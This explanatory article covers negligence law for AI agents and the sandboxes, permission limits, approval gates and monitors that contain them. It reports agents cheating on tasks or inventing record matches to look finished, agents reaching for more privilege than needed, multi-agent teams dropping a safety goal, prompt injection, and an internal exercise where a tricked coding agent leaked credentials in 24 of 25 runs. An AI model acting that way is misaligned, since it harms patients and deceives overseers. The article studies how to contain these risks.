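# Sandboxes, permission limits and monitoring of AI agents as a duty of care

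## AI agents, their unpredictability and the law of negligence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command shell, online accounts or physical devices. A person sets the goal, and the agent chooses and carries out the steps. Because those steps depend on what the agent encounters along the way, nobody can predict everything it will do. The people who build and run an agent can still limit what it can access, require human approval for certain actions, and monitor it while it works. If an agent injures someone and such precautions were missing, the injured person may sue for negligence, the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

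### Agents and the people around them

Most current agents are built around a language model. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes what developers add to it: a planning method that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, a memory (usually an external store of information), and tools that connect the model to outside websites and software. An agent asked to arrange a holiday abroad would have to compare destinations, choose one that suits the traveller's budget, book the flights and sort out a visa. The practical difference from a chatbot is that an agent can act, for example by running a phishing campaign rather than explaining how to run one.

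Writers disagree about how much independence the word "agent" implies. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, applies it to systems that work under some human oversight or none. This broad usage suits questions of liability because the parties to a lawsuit may well dispute how much oversight there was.

The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to work and sets its access, and the user gives it a task. For example, a software company might develop an agent for keeping medication records. A hospital deploys it and decides whether it may change the records or only read them. A pharmacist, as the user, asks it to merge duplicate entries. One party can hold two of these roles, as when someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both deployer and user. The person who gets hurt may hold none of them. Herbosch contrasts the driver who chooses an autonomous car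 with the hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some of an AI agent's unpredictability comes from inside the model. Language models select their outputs partly at random, and the effects accumulate over an agent's successive steps. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares the result to the butterfly effect, in which a tiny early difference grows into a large one. An agent with three sensible options at each of 20 steps has 3²⁰ possible paths, or about 3.5 billion. Removing this randomness would not make the agent predictable, because much of the variation comes from outside the model.

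One source of unpredictability is a changing environment. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gives the example of an elevator system that learns by trial and error how people move around an office tower. If a conference occupies the 34th floor for a week, the software should learn to keep idle elevators there, then unlearn the habit when the conference ends. The manufacturer supplies the learning rule, but what the system learns depends on the building's traffic. A language-model agent's behavior can also change with its environment, even without retraining. Mukherjee and Chang describe a research agent whose first search results influence which analytical framework it uses, so a change in those results can change the whole report.

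Tools are a second source of unpredictability. Kolt notes that an agent may use them to query a search engine, open an organisation's private data or supply a user's credentials to complete a financial transaction. A misreading that would lead a chatbot to write a wrong sentence can lead an agent with those credentials to make a wrong payment. The developer of the underlying model may not know which tools a deployer will later connect to it.

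Other agents are a third source of unpredictability, and there is experimental evidence of this. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and each treatment cost $4,000, so treating the 27 patients needed for the safety goal would already cost $1,080 per patient across the whole group. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

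With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. Teams tested the assembled program less often than single agents did, and their agents were less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed missed patients. Across the five models, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. On another task, a news recommender meant to keep out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, about 3 points. An operator who had tested the model only as a single agent could not have predicted either gap.

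The 59 points are not an accident rate, because the researchers built the conflict between the goals into the task and tested only Anthropic's models. Still, in real deployments too, a good record for one agent is little evidence of how a team of them will behave. Srinivasan and colleagues brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level by making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and giving everyone a written safety specification. The way people organised the work therefore affected behaviour that nobody could forecast in detail.

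### The responsibility gap

Matthias's conclusion about this kind of unpredictability still shapes the debate. He began from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The rule is based on the idea that the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by explaining in the operating manual how the machine will behave. A machine that changes its own behaviour after leaving the factory upsets this arrangement. His argument, which treats moral and legal responsibility together, runs roughly as follows.

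1. A person can justly answer for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. Machines that learn while they operate take part of their behaviour from their surroundings, and they make mistakes as a normal part of learning.
3. Human supervision often cannot make up for this. The machine may have better information than its supervisor or work too fast to follow, and expert supervision may cost too much.
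4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody can predict or control the machine well enough to answer for it. *(This is the premise that the controls have to defeat.)*
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. There will therefore be more and more harms for which no human can fairly bear responsibility. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

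The argument depends on what "well enough" means in the fourth step. Matthias set a high standard. He rejected the reply that people can predict learning machines statistically, because knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular elevator will make no error. He was just as doubtful about having a human check the machine's work. One of his examples was a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to confirm each diagnosis, he observed, nobody would need the machine. This is a serious objection to reviewing everything an agent does, but a much weaker one to reviewing the few actions that could do great damage.

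Matthias also conceded, in a footnote, that the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling that type of elevator without a proper warning of its dangers. This concession matters more for the law than he allowed, because a negligence claim likewise faults a decision that a person made beforehand, aware of the general danger. Herbosch accepts that developers and deployers cannot fully foresee what an agent will do, but thinks existing tort law needs only targeted refinements to deal with this. Mukherjee and Chang think human and machine choices are too entangled for that, and would replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault liability.

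### The controls

Engineers can control an agent in several ways without predicting everything it will do. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. A permission limit restricts which tools, credentials, amounts or settings the agent may use, and is enforced by software outside the model. An approval gate holds an action until a person, or a reviewer acting in a person's place, allows it. Gates make most sense for consequential actions, meaning those that are hard to reverse, affect third parties or can cause large losses. A runtime monitor observes the agent as it acts and can raise an alarm or stop it.

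AutoGPT, an early agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, needed the user's consent for certain actions. Kolt reports that its developers intended to relax this requirement over time and give the agent more autonomy. Developers have a reason to do this, since each pause for consent takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

A hospital that gives an AI agent read-only access to its records knows that the agent cannot change a dose while the restriction holds, even if it cannot predict which records the agent will open. Whether that knowledge is enough for a court depends on what the injured person has to prove.

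### What a negligence claim requires

In *Gipson v. Kasey* (2007), the Supreme Court of Arizona held that a plaintiff suing for negligence must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal connection between the conduct and the injury, and actual damages. A restaurant worker had brought prescription painkillers to a staff party and given eight of them to a colleague's girlfriend. The colleague took them from her, mixed them with alcohol and died in his sleep.

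Many American lawyers divide the causal element in two, which makes five elements in total. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute adopted in 2010, does so. It uses a "but-for" test for factual causation and deals separately with the scope of the defendant's liability, which older cases call proximate cause (Steenson, 2023). Suppose that the hospital's agent alters a dose while merging duplicate records, and a patient falls ill.

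| Element | What the patient must establish | In the hospital case | Who decides in a US court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant had to take reasonable care towards people in the patient's position | Did the hospital owe its patients care in how it ran the agent? | Judge |
| Breach | The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable person in that position | Would a reasonable hospital have let the agent change doses without approval? | Usually the jury |
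| Factual cause | The harm would not have happened but for the breach | Would read-only access or an approval gate have prevented the wrong dose? | Usually the jury |
| Scope of liability | The harm was of the general type that made the conduct careless | Is a wrong dose the sort of harm that makes free access to the records dangerous? | Usually the jury |
| Injury | The patient suffered a loss for which negligence law gives compensation | Did the patient suffer bodily harm? | Usually the jury |

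Judges decide duty because it concerns whole categories of cases. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an open torts textbook, explains that judges see many disputes and can recognise recurring patterns, while jurors bring everyday experience to the facts of one. In *Gipson*, the Arizona court decided only that the worker owed a duty, based on statutes against passing on prescription drugs, and sent the case back for the other elements. A judge can still decide those elements without the jury when the answer is clear. For example, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, scope of risk goes to the fact finder unless there is no triable issue. But a Texas judge, in an opinion on the Texas Courts website, called negligence and proximate cause "quintessential jury questions", and two juries may well disagree about the same missing safeguard.

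The "duty to sandbox" that people sometimes speak of is, in the courts' terms, a duty to take reasonable care, which may require a sandbox in a particular case. The *Gipson* court warned against writing specific details of conduct into the duty itself, because doing so confuses duty with breach and causation. When an agent physically injures someone, a duty will often be easy to establish and the argument will be about breach, since under the Restatement anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care.

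Foreseeability has no settled place among the elements of negligence. CALI reports that in most cases today, a duty exists if it was foreseeable that the defendant's actions would harm the plaintiff. The Arizona court refused to consider foreseeability when deciding duty and left it to the jury under breach and causation, and the Third Restatement takes the same approach. A deployer who argues that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did may therefore persuade a judge to end the case early in one state, but may have to persuade a jury in another.

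As CALI notes, courts have generally held that there is no duty to prevent purely economic loss. A deployer may therefore not be liable in negligence when its agent costs a stranger money without injuring anyone or damaging anything, however carelessly the deployer set it up. This is a large exclusion because much of the work that companies now give to agents is office work, where financial loss is the most likely kind. Contracts between the parties may cover some of these losses.

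A negligence claim can name more than one defendant. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a negligence regime for AI in which courts would examine how carefully creators had designed, tested, deployed and maintained a system, and could also find users at fault for careless use. A commentary from the Justice Speakers Institute points out that fault can be divided among a developer who failed to warn, a deployer who failed to supervise and a user who relied on the system unreasonably. In the hospital case, the software company might share the blame if it supplied the agent with permission to edit records switched on and gave no warning about it.

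Negligence is state law in the United States, so its details vary. Other common-law systems, such as those of England, Canada and Australia, use similar elements, though they usually call scope of liability "remoteness". In England, a judge without a jury normally decides all the elements. CALI traces the modern American idea of duty in part to an English case of 1883, *Heaven v. Pender*, which tied the duty to danger that anyone of ordinary sense would recognise.

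Anyone judging a case like the hospital's has to decide whether sandboxes, permission limits, approval gates and monitors make an agent's behaviour foreseeable enough to support a legal standard of care. They also have to decide whether a developer or deployer who leaves out these controls should be found negligent.

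## Deciding what must be foreseeable

A person who runs an AI agent might try to foresee its next action, the type of harm it may cause, or the outer limit of what it can do. At the hospital whose agent merges duplicate medication records, the staff cannot predict which two records it will merge next, but they can foresee that a bad merge may lead to a patient getting the wrong dose and that, if the agent has read-only access, it will not change any dose. Much of the disagreement about agents and negligence comes from treating these three kinds of foresight as one.

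| What one might foresee | In the hospital case | Does negligence law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | The agent will merge these two patients' records this afternoon | Usually not, though some states come close to requiring it when a judge decides duty |
| The type of harm | A patient may receive a wrong dose | Yes, for breach and scope of liability, and in most states for duty as well |
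| The outer limit | An agent with read-only access cannot change a dose | No, but it helps to show which types of harm the hospital had to consider |

### Duty, breach and scope of liability

The best-known American decision on foreseeability and duty is *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928), from the New York Court of Appeals. A railway guard pushed a man who was struggling to board a moving train, and the man dropped a small parcel of fireworks wrapped in newspaper. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales many feet away, which injured Helen Palsgraf. She lost her case. Chief Judge Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed", and nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone standing so far away.

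Defendants in agent cases will want to rely on this, but Cardozo added that someone who launches a force known to be destructive may still be liable when it takes an unexpected path. The guard did not know that the parcel could explode, whereas a deployer who gives an agent the password to a payment system knows what the agent can access with it. Judge Andrews went further in his dissent, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that a careless person is liable even for unforeseeable consequences if they are closely enough connected to the carelessness.

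Section 7 of the Third Restatement presumes a duty and leaves foreseeability to the jury, which is closer to Andrews, but most states have not followed it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes three approaches. Oregon courts in effect presume that harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska courts presume a duty but let strong policy reasons displace it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose. An agent's novelty helps a defendant most under New York's approach, because a judge may dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

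Breach depends on the risks a reasonable person would have seen at the time. Section 3 of the Restatement lists the main considerations as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. The exact injury that results does not determine whether there was a breach. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. By the same reasoning, two hospitals that give the same agent the same unnecessary power to edit records are equally careless, even if only one has an accident.

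An unexpected course of events matters most in deciding the scope of liability, and the most useful case for agents is Scottish. In November 1958 Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, some of the paraffin vaporised, and the vapour exploded. The younger boy fell in and was badly burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion.

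Hughes won on appeal to the House of Lords in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. It made no difference that these burns were worse than anyone would have predicted, or how they came about. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way". An agent with too much access could fairly be described the same way. He left room for a defence where a new and unexpected factor is the real cause of the accident. His example came from an earlier case about a tea urn that scalded some children. If the ceiling had fallen on the urn, the owner of the premises would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children out of the way.

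The result in *Hughes* depended on how the judges described the harm. One of the Scottish judges thought an explosion different in kind from anything foreseeable, while Lord Jenkins found the distinction between burning and exploding too fine to accept. Lawyers will have the same argument about agents. As Abungu points out, plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms and defendants will describe the particular chain of events. A description can be so general ("the agent caused harm") that every harm is foreseeable, or so specific ("the agent merged two patients called Ana Silva after a software update changed the date format") that no harm is.

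Section 29 of the Third Restatement offers a way to decide what must be foreseeable, because it limits liability to the risks that made the conduct careless. The Restatement illustrates this with a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the hunter is not liable for the injury, because the risk that made handing over the gun careless was that it might go off.

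When an agent causes harm, the question is what the missing control was meant to prevent. Hospitals make records read-only to prevent wrong entries, so if an agent can edit them and a wrong entry leads to a wrong dose, that harm is within the risk, however strangely the agent came to make the entry. If the same agent emails staff a false fire alarm and a nurse falls on the stairs, the power to edit records played no part in the injury, so the nurse would have to show that the hospital was careless about the email account.

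### The case that agents defeat foreseeability

*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that AI undermines foreseeability. It predates today's agents and is about tools that advise a person, such as software that recommends treatments to a doctor. Selbst accepts that the type of harm, the risk and the likely victims all remain foreseeable with such tools. A wrong diagnosis hurts the same patient in the same way whether or not software contributed to it. The individual error is harder to foresee. Doctors use these tools to find patterns that they would miss themselves, so they often cannot tell whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

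One of Selbst's examples is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained on hospital data to predict deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because people with asthma notice breathing problems early and hospitals treat them as emergencies. But a doctor who relied on the model to send them home would have made a bad mistake. The researchers noticed the problem because they had built the model so that people could inspect what it had learned, and because any doctor can see that asthma matters to pneumonia. Selbst observes that if the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctors would have had no idea whether to believe it.

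If greater care by users would not prevent the errors, courts seem able only to hold users liable for every error or for none, and neither approach is negligence. Selbst therefore calls the errors functionally unforeseeable, even though they satisfy the usual legal tests for foreseeability.

This is a problem for advisers' tools, but less of one for agents, because a deployer can take precautions before the agent starts. The hospital may be unable to make its agent misread fewer names, but it can have the agent propose mergers for a pharmacist to carry out, so that a misreading no longer changes a dose by itself. This reduces the expected harm even if the agent makes just as many errors. Selbst's difficulty returns when the job requires the dangerous power, as with an agent that adjusts insulin pumps overnight and so must be able to change doses. A cap on the size of each change would limit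 the damage from a wrong decision, but some wrong decisions would still take effect.

Selbst was less confident about systems that act alone and do many different things. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game was so odd that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in Go. Selbst wrote that AlphaGo would have been unpredictable in a different sense if it had avoided defeat by calling in a bomb threat. Single-purpose systems cause the types of harm that go with their purpose, but more general and autonomous systems might cause other types, as Herbosch concedes about future systems. Agents that write software, send email and make purchases no longer have a single purpose, so defenders of foreseeability need another reason to think that the types of harm are limited.

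Permission limits can narrow the range of harms a deployer must foresee. AlphaGo could not make a bomb threat because it had no access to a telephone. An agent confined to a copy of one database can affect the outside world in only a limited number of ways, however general its abilities. A deployer who connects it to email, a bank account and the open internet has chosen to make the list of possible harms much longer. Selbst mentions a related paradox, described by the torts scholar David Owen, that more of what a system does may count as foreseeable once people know it might do anything at all.

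According to Mukherjee and Chang, liability for AI has depended on either the user's control over the output or the manufacturer's ability to foresee how people will use the system, and agents weaken both. Someone who drafts a contract with a chatbot and checks it has control, and the maker of a narrow diagnostic device can foresee its uses. With an agent, the user no longer directs each step, and the system drifts into new uses, a drift they call function creep. Their example is an AI built to draft contracts that ends up making financial forecasts.

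Permission limits can stop the contract-drafting agent from trading shares, but not from writing a bad forecast that somebody then believes, because that takes only the ability to write. Harm that comes through a reader's trust is therefore harder to contain than harm that requires a password. Mukherjee and Chang give considerable weight to precautions taken in advance. They favour strict liability in high-risk fields, but would reduce it for organisations that can show proper risk assessment, testing, monitoring and oversight. Their objection to negligence is mostly about who should pay when nobody can trace a cause, and much less about whether precautions are possible.

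Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies Matthias's argument to agents that commit crimes, arguing that developers, deployers and users all lack "complete control" over what such an agent does. This is true, and it matters to some extent in criminal law, where a conviction often requires proof of what the accused intended or knew. But negligence has never required complete control. For example, a building contractor has to fence the site despite having no control over the weather or the children next door.

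Herbosch replies to these arguments by looking at the decision to rely on the agent. Deployers know that an agent will sometimes be wrong and roughly what its errors could do, so they take a risk in relying on it, and courts have long decided whether a risk was reasonable to take. Doctors do not have to save every patient, but they must not expose patients to risks that a competent doctor would not run. Where nobody can supervise an agent's individual outputs, Herbosch argues, the question becomes whether it was reasonable to deploy it and to keep using it. Continued use matters in practice because a hospital that had good reasons to start using an agent in January may have none by March if the pharmacists have been correcting its mergers every day.

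### Whether developers chose the unpredictability

Abungu accepts much of this but worries about claims that never reach a jury. In one example in the article, a hospital's scheduling agent moves a critical cardiac patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. In a state where courts examine foreseeability case by case when deciding duty, that argument could end the lawsuit before it reaches a jury.

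Abungu proposes that judges in those states treat personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. The rule would cover any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended), but not purely financial losses. The family would still have to prove carelessness and causation to a jury.

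The justification is that developers chose the unpredictability. Engineers always decide which features of a problem to represent. Abungu takes an example from earlier work by Selbst and others, in which the designer of a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and ignores where they come from. AI developers make larger choices of this kind. They use huge neural networks instead of simple decision trees, whose rules people can read, because the networks perform better. They often specify a reward and let the system learn how to obtain it, instead of writing out what it should do in each situation. Because developers accepted unpredictability in exchange for performance, they should not be able to use it as an excuse.

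Abungu answers the objection that opacity is simply a property of such complex systems by arguing that building systems this complex is a choice. That is correct, but the alternative is harder than it sounds, because nobody can build a general-purpose agent out of simple decision trees. A developer must often choose between an unpredictable agent and no agent, and a court that blames developers for choosing the agent is close to saying that they should not sell agents at all. Abungu avoids that conclusion by limiting the argument to duty.

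The claim is weaker for unpredictability that comes from outside the model. Even a developer who could read the model perfectly could not predict which web page an agent will open on a given day or what the page will contain. In Matthias's elevator example, the developer decided to build a system that responds to traffic, and the owner decided to install it. But no engineer decided that a conference would fill the 34th floor, and neither decision made the traffic more predictable.

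Deciding what must be foreseeable is even harder when agents work together. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, the same model behaved differently depending on how people organised the team of agents. The developer had chosen the model, but whoever sets up such a team chooses how it divides the work, and in a real hospital that would often be the deployer. If unpredictability depends on people's choices, much of it is attributable to those who connect an agent to other agents and to live data.

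So Abungu's claim is better framed in terms of exposure. Developers and deployers choose how much an agent can encounter and how much it can do in response, even though they cannot choose what it will encounter. This version spreads responsibility more widely than Abungu's rule, which covers only developers. It also gives the developer in the cardiac case a better argument than "nobody could have known", because the developer can say that the hospital connected the agent to data it was never tested on. A jury can then compare the two parties' choices.

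Deliberate attacks are a harder case. In prompt injection, an outsider may plant instructions in a document or web page for an agent to read and obey. This technique is now so well known that an agent that reads strangers' messages while holding valuable passwords looks much more like the unattended lamp than Lord Reid's falling ceiling. A defendant might still compare the attack to the ceiling, which would have been plausible when the technique was new.

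### Known unpredictability as a reason to confine

These replies suggest an argument against the usual defence that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. A deployer who says this is admitting that they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was unpredictable. If some of the actions available to the agent could hurt people, and the deployer could have blocked them without predicting which one it would take, then its unpredictability was a reason to block them.

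A sandbox, like a fence around a building site, protects against events that nobody has thought of. This answers a serious objection to loosening the foreseeability requirement. The torts scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu discusses, say that liability for unforeseeable harm will not make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot foresee. Their objection holds only for precautions aimed at a specific event.

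Unpredictability alone, though, does not justify confining an agent. Employees, customers and the weather are unpredictable too, and an unpredictable chess program needs no sandbox because the worst it can do is lose a game. Unpredictability is a reason for confinement only when the agent can do serious harm and the harm prevented would outweigh the burden of confinement. Nor does unpredictability show that a particular injury was of a foreseeable type. If knowing that an agent "might do anything" were enough, foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

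The law on dangerous animals includes both of these restrictions. Under section 509 of the Second Restatement of Torts, the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable for harm it does if the keeper knows, or has reason to know, that it is abnormally dangerous for its kind. The keeper need not have predicted when the animal would do harm or to whom, but is strictly liable only for harm that results from the known dangerous tendency. For example, an owner who knows that a dog bites is strictly liable if it bites the postman, but not if the postman trips over the dog while it is asleep on the path.

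Mukherjee and Chang cite this rule as a parallel to AI, while noting that AI systems reason in ways that animals do not. A more important difference here is that the keeper of a dog known to be dangerous is liable even if the fence was excellent, whereas a deployer sued in negligence can defend itself by showing that its sandbox was reasonable. These cases therefore help show what a defendant must know, but they are little help in deciding how much care is enough. The closer comparison on that question is with ordinary dogs, whose owners are liable only if they were careless, for example by letting a boisterous dog run loose beside a busy road.

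Negligent entrustment is an even closer analogy. Under section 390 of the Second Restatement, someone who lends a thing to a person likely to use it dangerously, because of youth, inexperience or some other reason, may be liable for the resulting injuries. The usual example is lending a car to an unfit driver. Giving an agent a password or control of a machine looks similar, because in both cases the defendant gives a dangerous power to a person or agent whose conduct the defendant will not control in detail.

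The doctrine of negligent entrustment assumes that the borrower is a person, so a court might refuse to apply it directly to software, but a plaintiff could make the same point through an ordinary negligence claim. The comparison shows how specific the defendant's knowledge has to be. Lending a car is not negligent just because drivers sometimes crash. The lender must have had reason to doubt this driver. Similarly, knowing that AI makes mistakes should not be enough to make a deployer negligent. A finding of negligence should require some reason to worry about this agent, or about agents of this kind with this sort of access.

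Published test results may give a deployer reason to expect that an agent will break rules. Suppose a testing firm publishes a list of how often different AI agents cheat on tasks, with rates from 1% of test runs for the best model to 60% for the worst. A deployer who picks a model from the bottom of the list and gives it broad access will find it hard to claim surprise when the model breaks the rules of a task.

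Even so, cheating is a type of conduct, and the legal test is whether a type of harm was foreseeable, so someone has to explain how one could lead to the other. In the hospital's case, a model that cheats to appear to have finished might invent a match between two records it cannot reconcile, which could put one patient's drugs on another patient's chart. With that explanation, the figures are useful evidence that a wrong dose was foreseeable, and not only that the model is unreliable.

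Even a low rate of cheating can mean several incidents when an agent does many jobs. If the hospital chose the best model on the list and its agent cheated in 1% of 1,000 jobs, it would cheat ten times. The rate in practice may not match the test rate exactly, because test scenarios differ from hospital work. Figures published in December are not evidence of what a deployer ought to have known in June, although the deployer's own logs might be.

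### California's AB 316

California has barred one version of the unpredictability defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section defines AI broadly, covering systems with varying levels of autonomy, so a defendant cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its software was not an agent.

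The section does not create a duty, set a standard of care or make anyone strictly liable. It expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets defendants present evidence that someone else was at fault. A hospital in California could therefore still argue that it knew of nothing that suggested this type of harm, that the patient would have received the wrong dose even if the agent had had read-only access, or that the software company had switched on editing without telling anyone.

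Cases will be difficult when the forbidden argument sounds like the permitted one. The developer in Abungu's cardiac example would say that the error "emerged" from the agent's planning, which looks like the defence the statute forbids, and that no one could have anticipated it, which looks like the evidence about foreseeability that the statute allows. The distinction between an action and a type of harm helps here. Evidence that nobody could have predicted the agent's particular decision only shows that the agent acted autonomously, and should not excuse the developer. But a jury should hear evidence that nobody had reason to expect scheduling errors to endanger patients, because it concerns the type of harm, although the jury in this example would probably not believe it. The text of the statute does not make this distinction, so the courts will have to make it.

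AB 316 stops a defendant from avoiding liability by blaming the AI alone. But a plaintiff may still lose if every human involved behaved reasonably.

### Whether limits restore control

That possibility worried Matthias, who thought that responsibility requires knowledge of the relevant facts and a choice among alternatives. A hospital that restricts its agent meets both conditions for the restriction itself, because it knows what the agent can reach and could have chosen otherwise. It meets neither condition for what the agent does inside the restriction. Limits let people control how bad the outcome can be, but not which outcome occurs.

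Philosophers disagree about whether anything important is then missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that Matthias treated several problems as one. One concerns culpability, or who deserves blame. Two concern accountability, because people may be unable to explain to one another, or to the public, why a system did what it did. The last concerns what they call active responsibility, because the people who build and use these systems may not recognise their duty to prevent harm.

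Limits on an agent help most with active responsibility, because someone has to decide what the agent may access, and with culpability, because that decision can be traced to a person. They do almost nothing to explain why the agent chose one permitted action over another. For example, a patient's family may learn exactly who gave the agent its access without ever finding out why it merged those two records.

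Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as a solution, with two conditions. The system's behaviour should respond to the relevant human reasons, and it should be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. A well-documented permission limit does much to meet the second condition but little to meet the first, since putting an agent in a sandbox may not make it any more responsive to a patient's welfare.

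Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), they argue that when an autonomous machine does harm, either nobody is to blame, as with many accidents, or the blame is indirect and falls on designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who shaped the machine. They think we should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine has too little control over its own behaviour to keep the risk morally acceptable. Negligence lawyers think in a similar way. The idea also suggests a use for sandboxes that Matthias did not consider, because an agent whose judgement is too poor for it to run unrestricted may pose an acceptable risk once it is confined.

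Peter Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022) that those who believe in responsibility gaps need to say more clearly when a gap arises and why it would be bad. The first demand is a fair one to make of anyone who applies Matthias's argument to a confined agent. If people knowingly accepted a limited risk and can answer for accepting it, it is not obvious what further responsibility ought to exist.

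The second demand is easier to understand from the patient's side. Suppose the hospital lets its agent change doses by up to 5%, sends anything larger to a pharmacist, and has good medical grounds for that limit. The agent makes a mistaken change of 4%, and a patient with an unusual sensitivity falls seriously ill. The hospital is responsible for choosing the limit, but the limit was reasonable. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could call this a blameless harm and Matthias could call it a responsibility gap, but under negligence law the patient gets no compensation either way.

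## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

A hospital that wants to cap its agent's dose changes at 5% needs something other than the agent to enforce the cap. Sandboxes and permission limits do this by building limits into ordinary software or hardware around the agent. This is safer than writing the cap into the model's instructions, because the agent may misread them or obey a contrary instruction that it finds in a document.

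Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested how well instructions work alone. Jing told three language models to require approval before any dangerous action, then asked each to judge 150 proposed actions five times. The models let through 78% of the dangerous actions. The scoring was strict, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would grant its own request. That strictness doesn't explain the models' inconsistency as easily. The five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

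According to *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study covering eight fields of work, agents commonly pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. They do so more often after the weaker tool has briefly failed, and instructions helped only a little in that situation.

### How a sandbox isolates an agent

A program cannot open a file or contact a website by itself. It has to ask the operating system, whose core, the kernel, either carries out the request or refuses it. Sandboxes exploit this dependence. On a Linux computer the isolation works roughly like this:

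1. The kernel gives the agent's programs their own view of the disk. They can write to one folder, usually the project they are working on. They can read some others and cannot see the rest.
2. The agent's programs run in a namespace, a Linux feature that hides the other programs on the machine from them. Control groups, another Linux feature, cap the memory and processor time they can use. Any program that the agent starts inherits the same restrictions, so the agent cannot get around them by writing a script and running that instead.
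3. The sandbox has no network connection, or it sends all traffic through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses.

An agent needs both file and network restrictions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code, explains that an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, while an agent with open file access could tamper with the system until it gained network access. *How we contain Claude across products*, also from Anthropic, describes a later internal security exercise without these restrictions. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included a harmful one, and the agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, they didn't look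 suspicious to the model. Hiding the credentials or blocking the outside address would have prevented the leak regardless of how the model judged the request.

Choosing good settings depends partly on experience. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes agents run with a read-only system disk, one writable task folder, no route to the internet, and temporary storage limited to 8 GB and 2 GB. The researchers set the storage limits because the smallest model had got stuck in a loop during a trial run and filled the disk. Nobody had predicted that loop, but a storage limit can stop future loops from filling the disk even if nobody predicts them.

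Commercial products use similar rules. By default, the code editor Zed does not allow its agent's terminal and web tools to write outside the project folders or make network requests. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents such as OpenAI's Codex run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files, so a mistake in one task cannot affect another.

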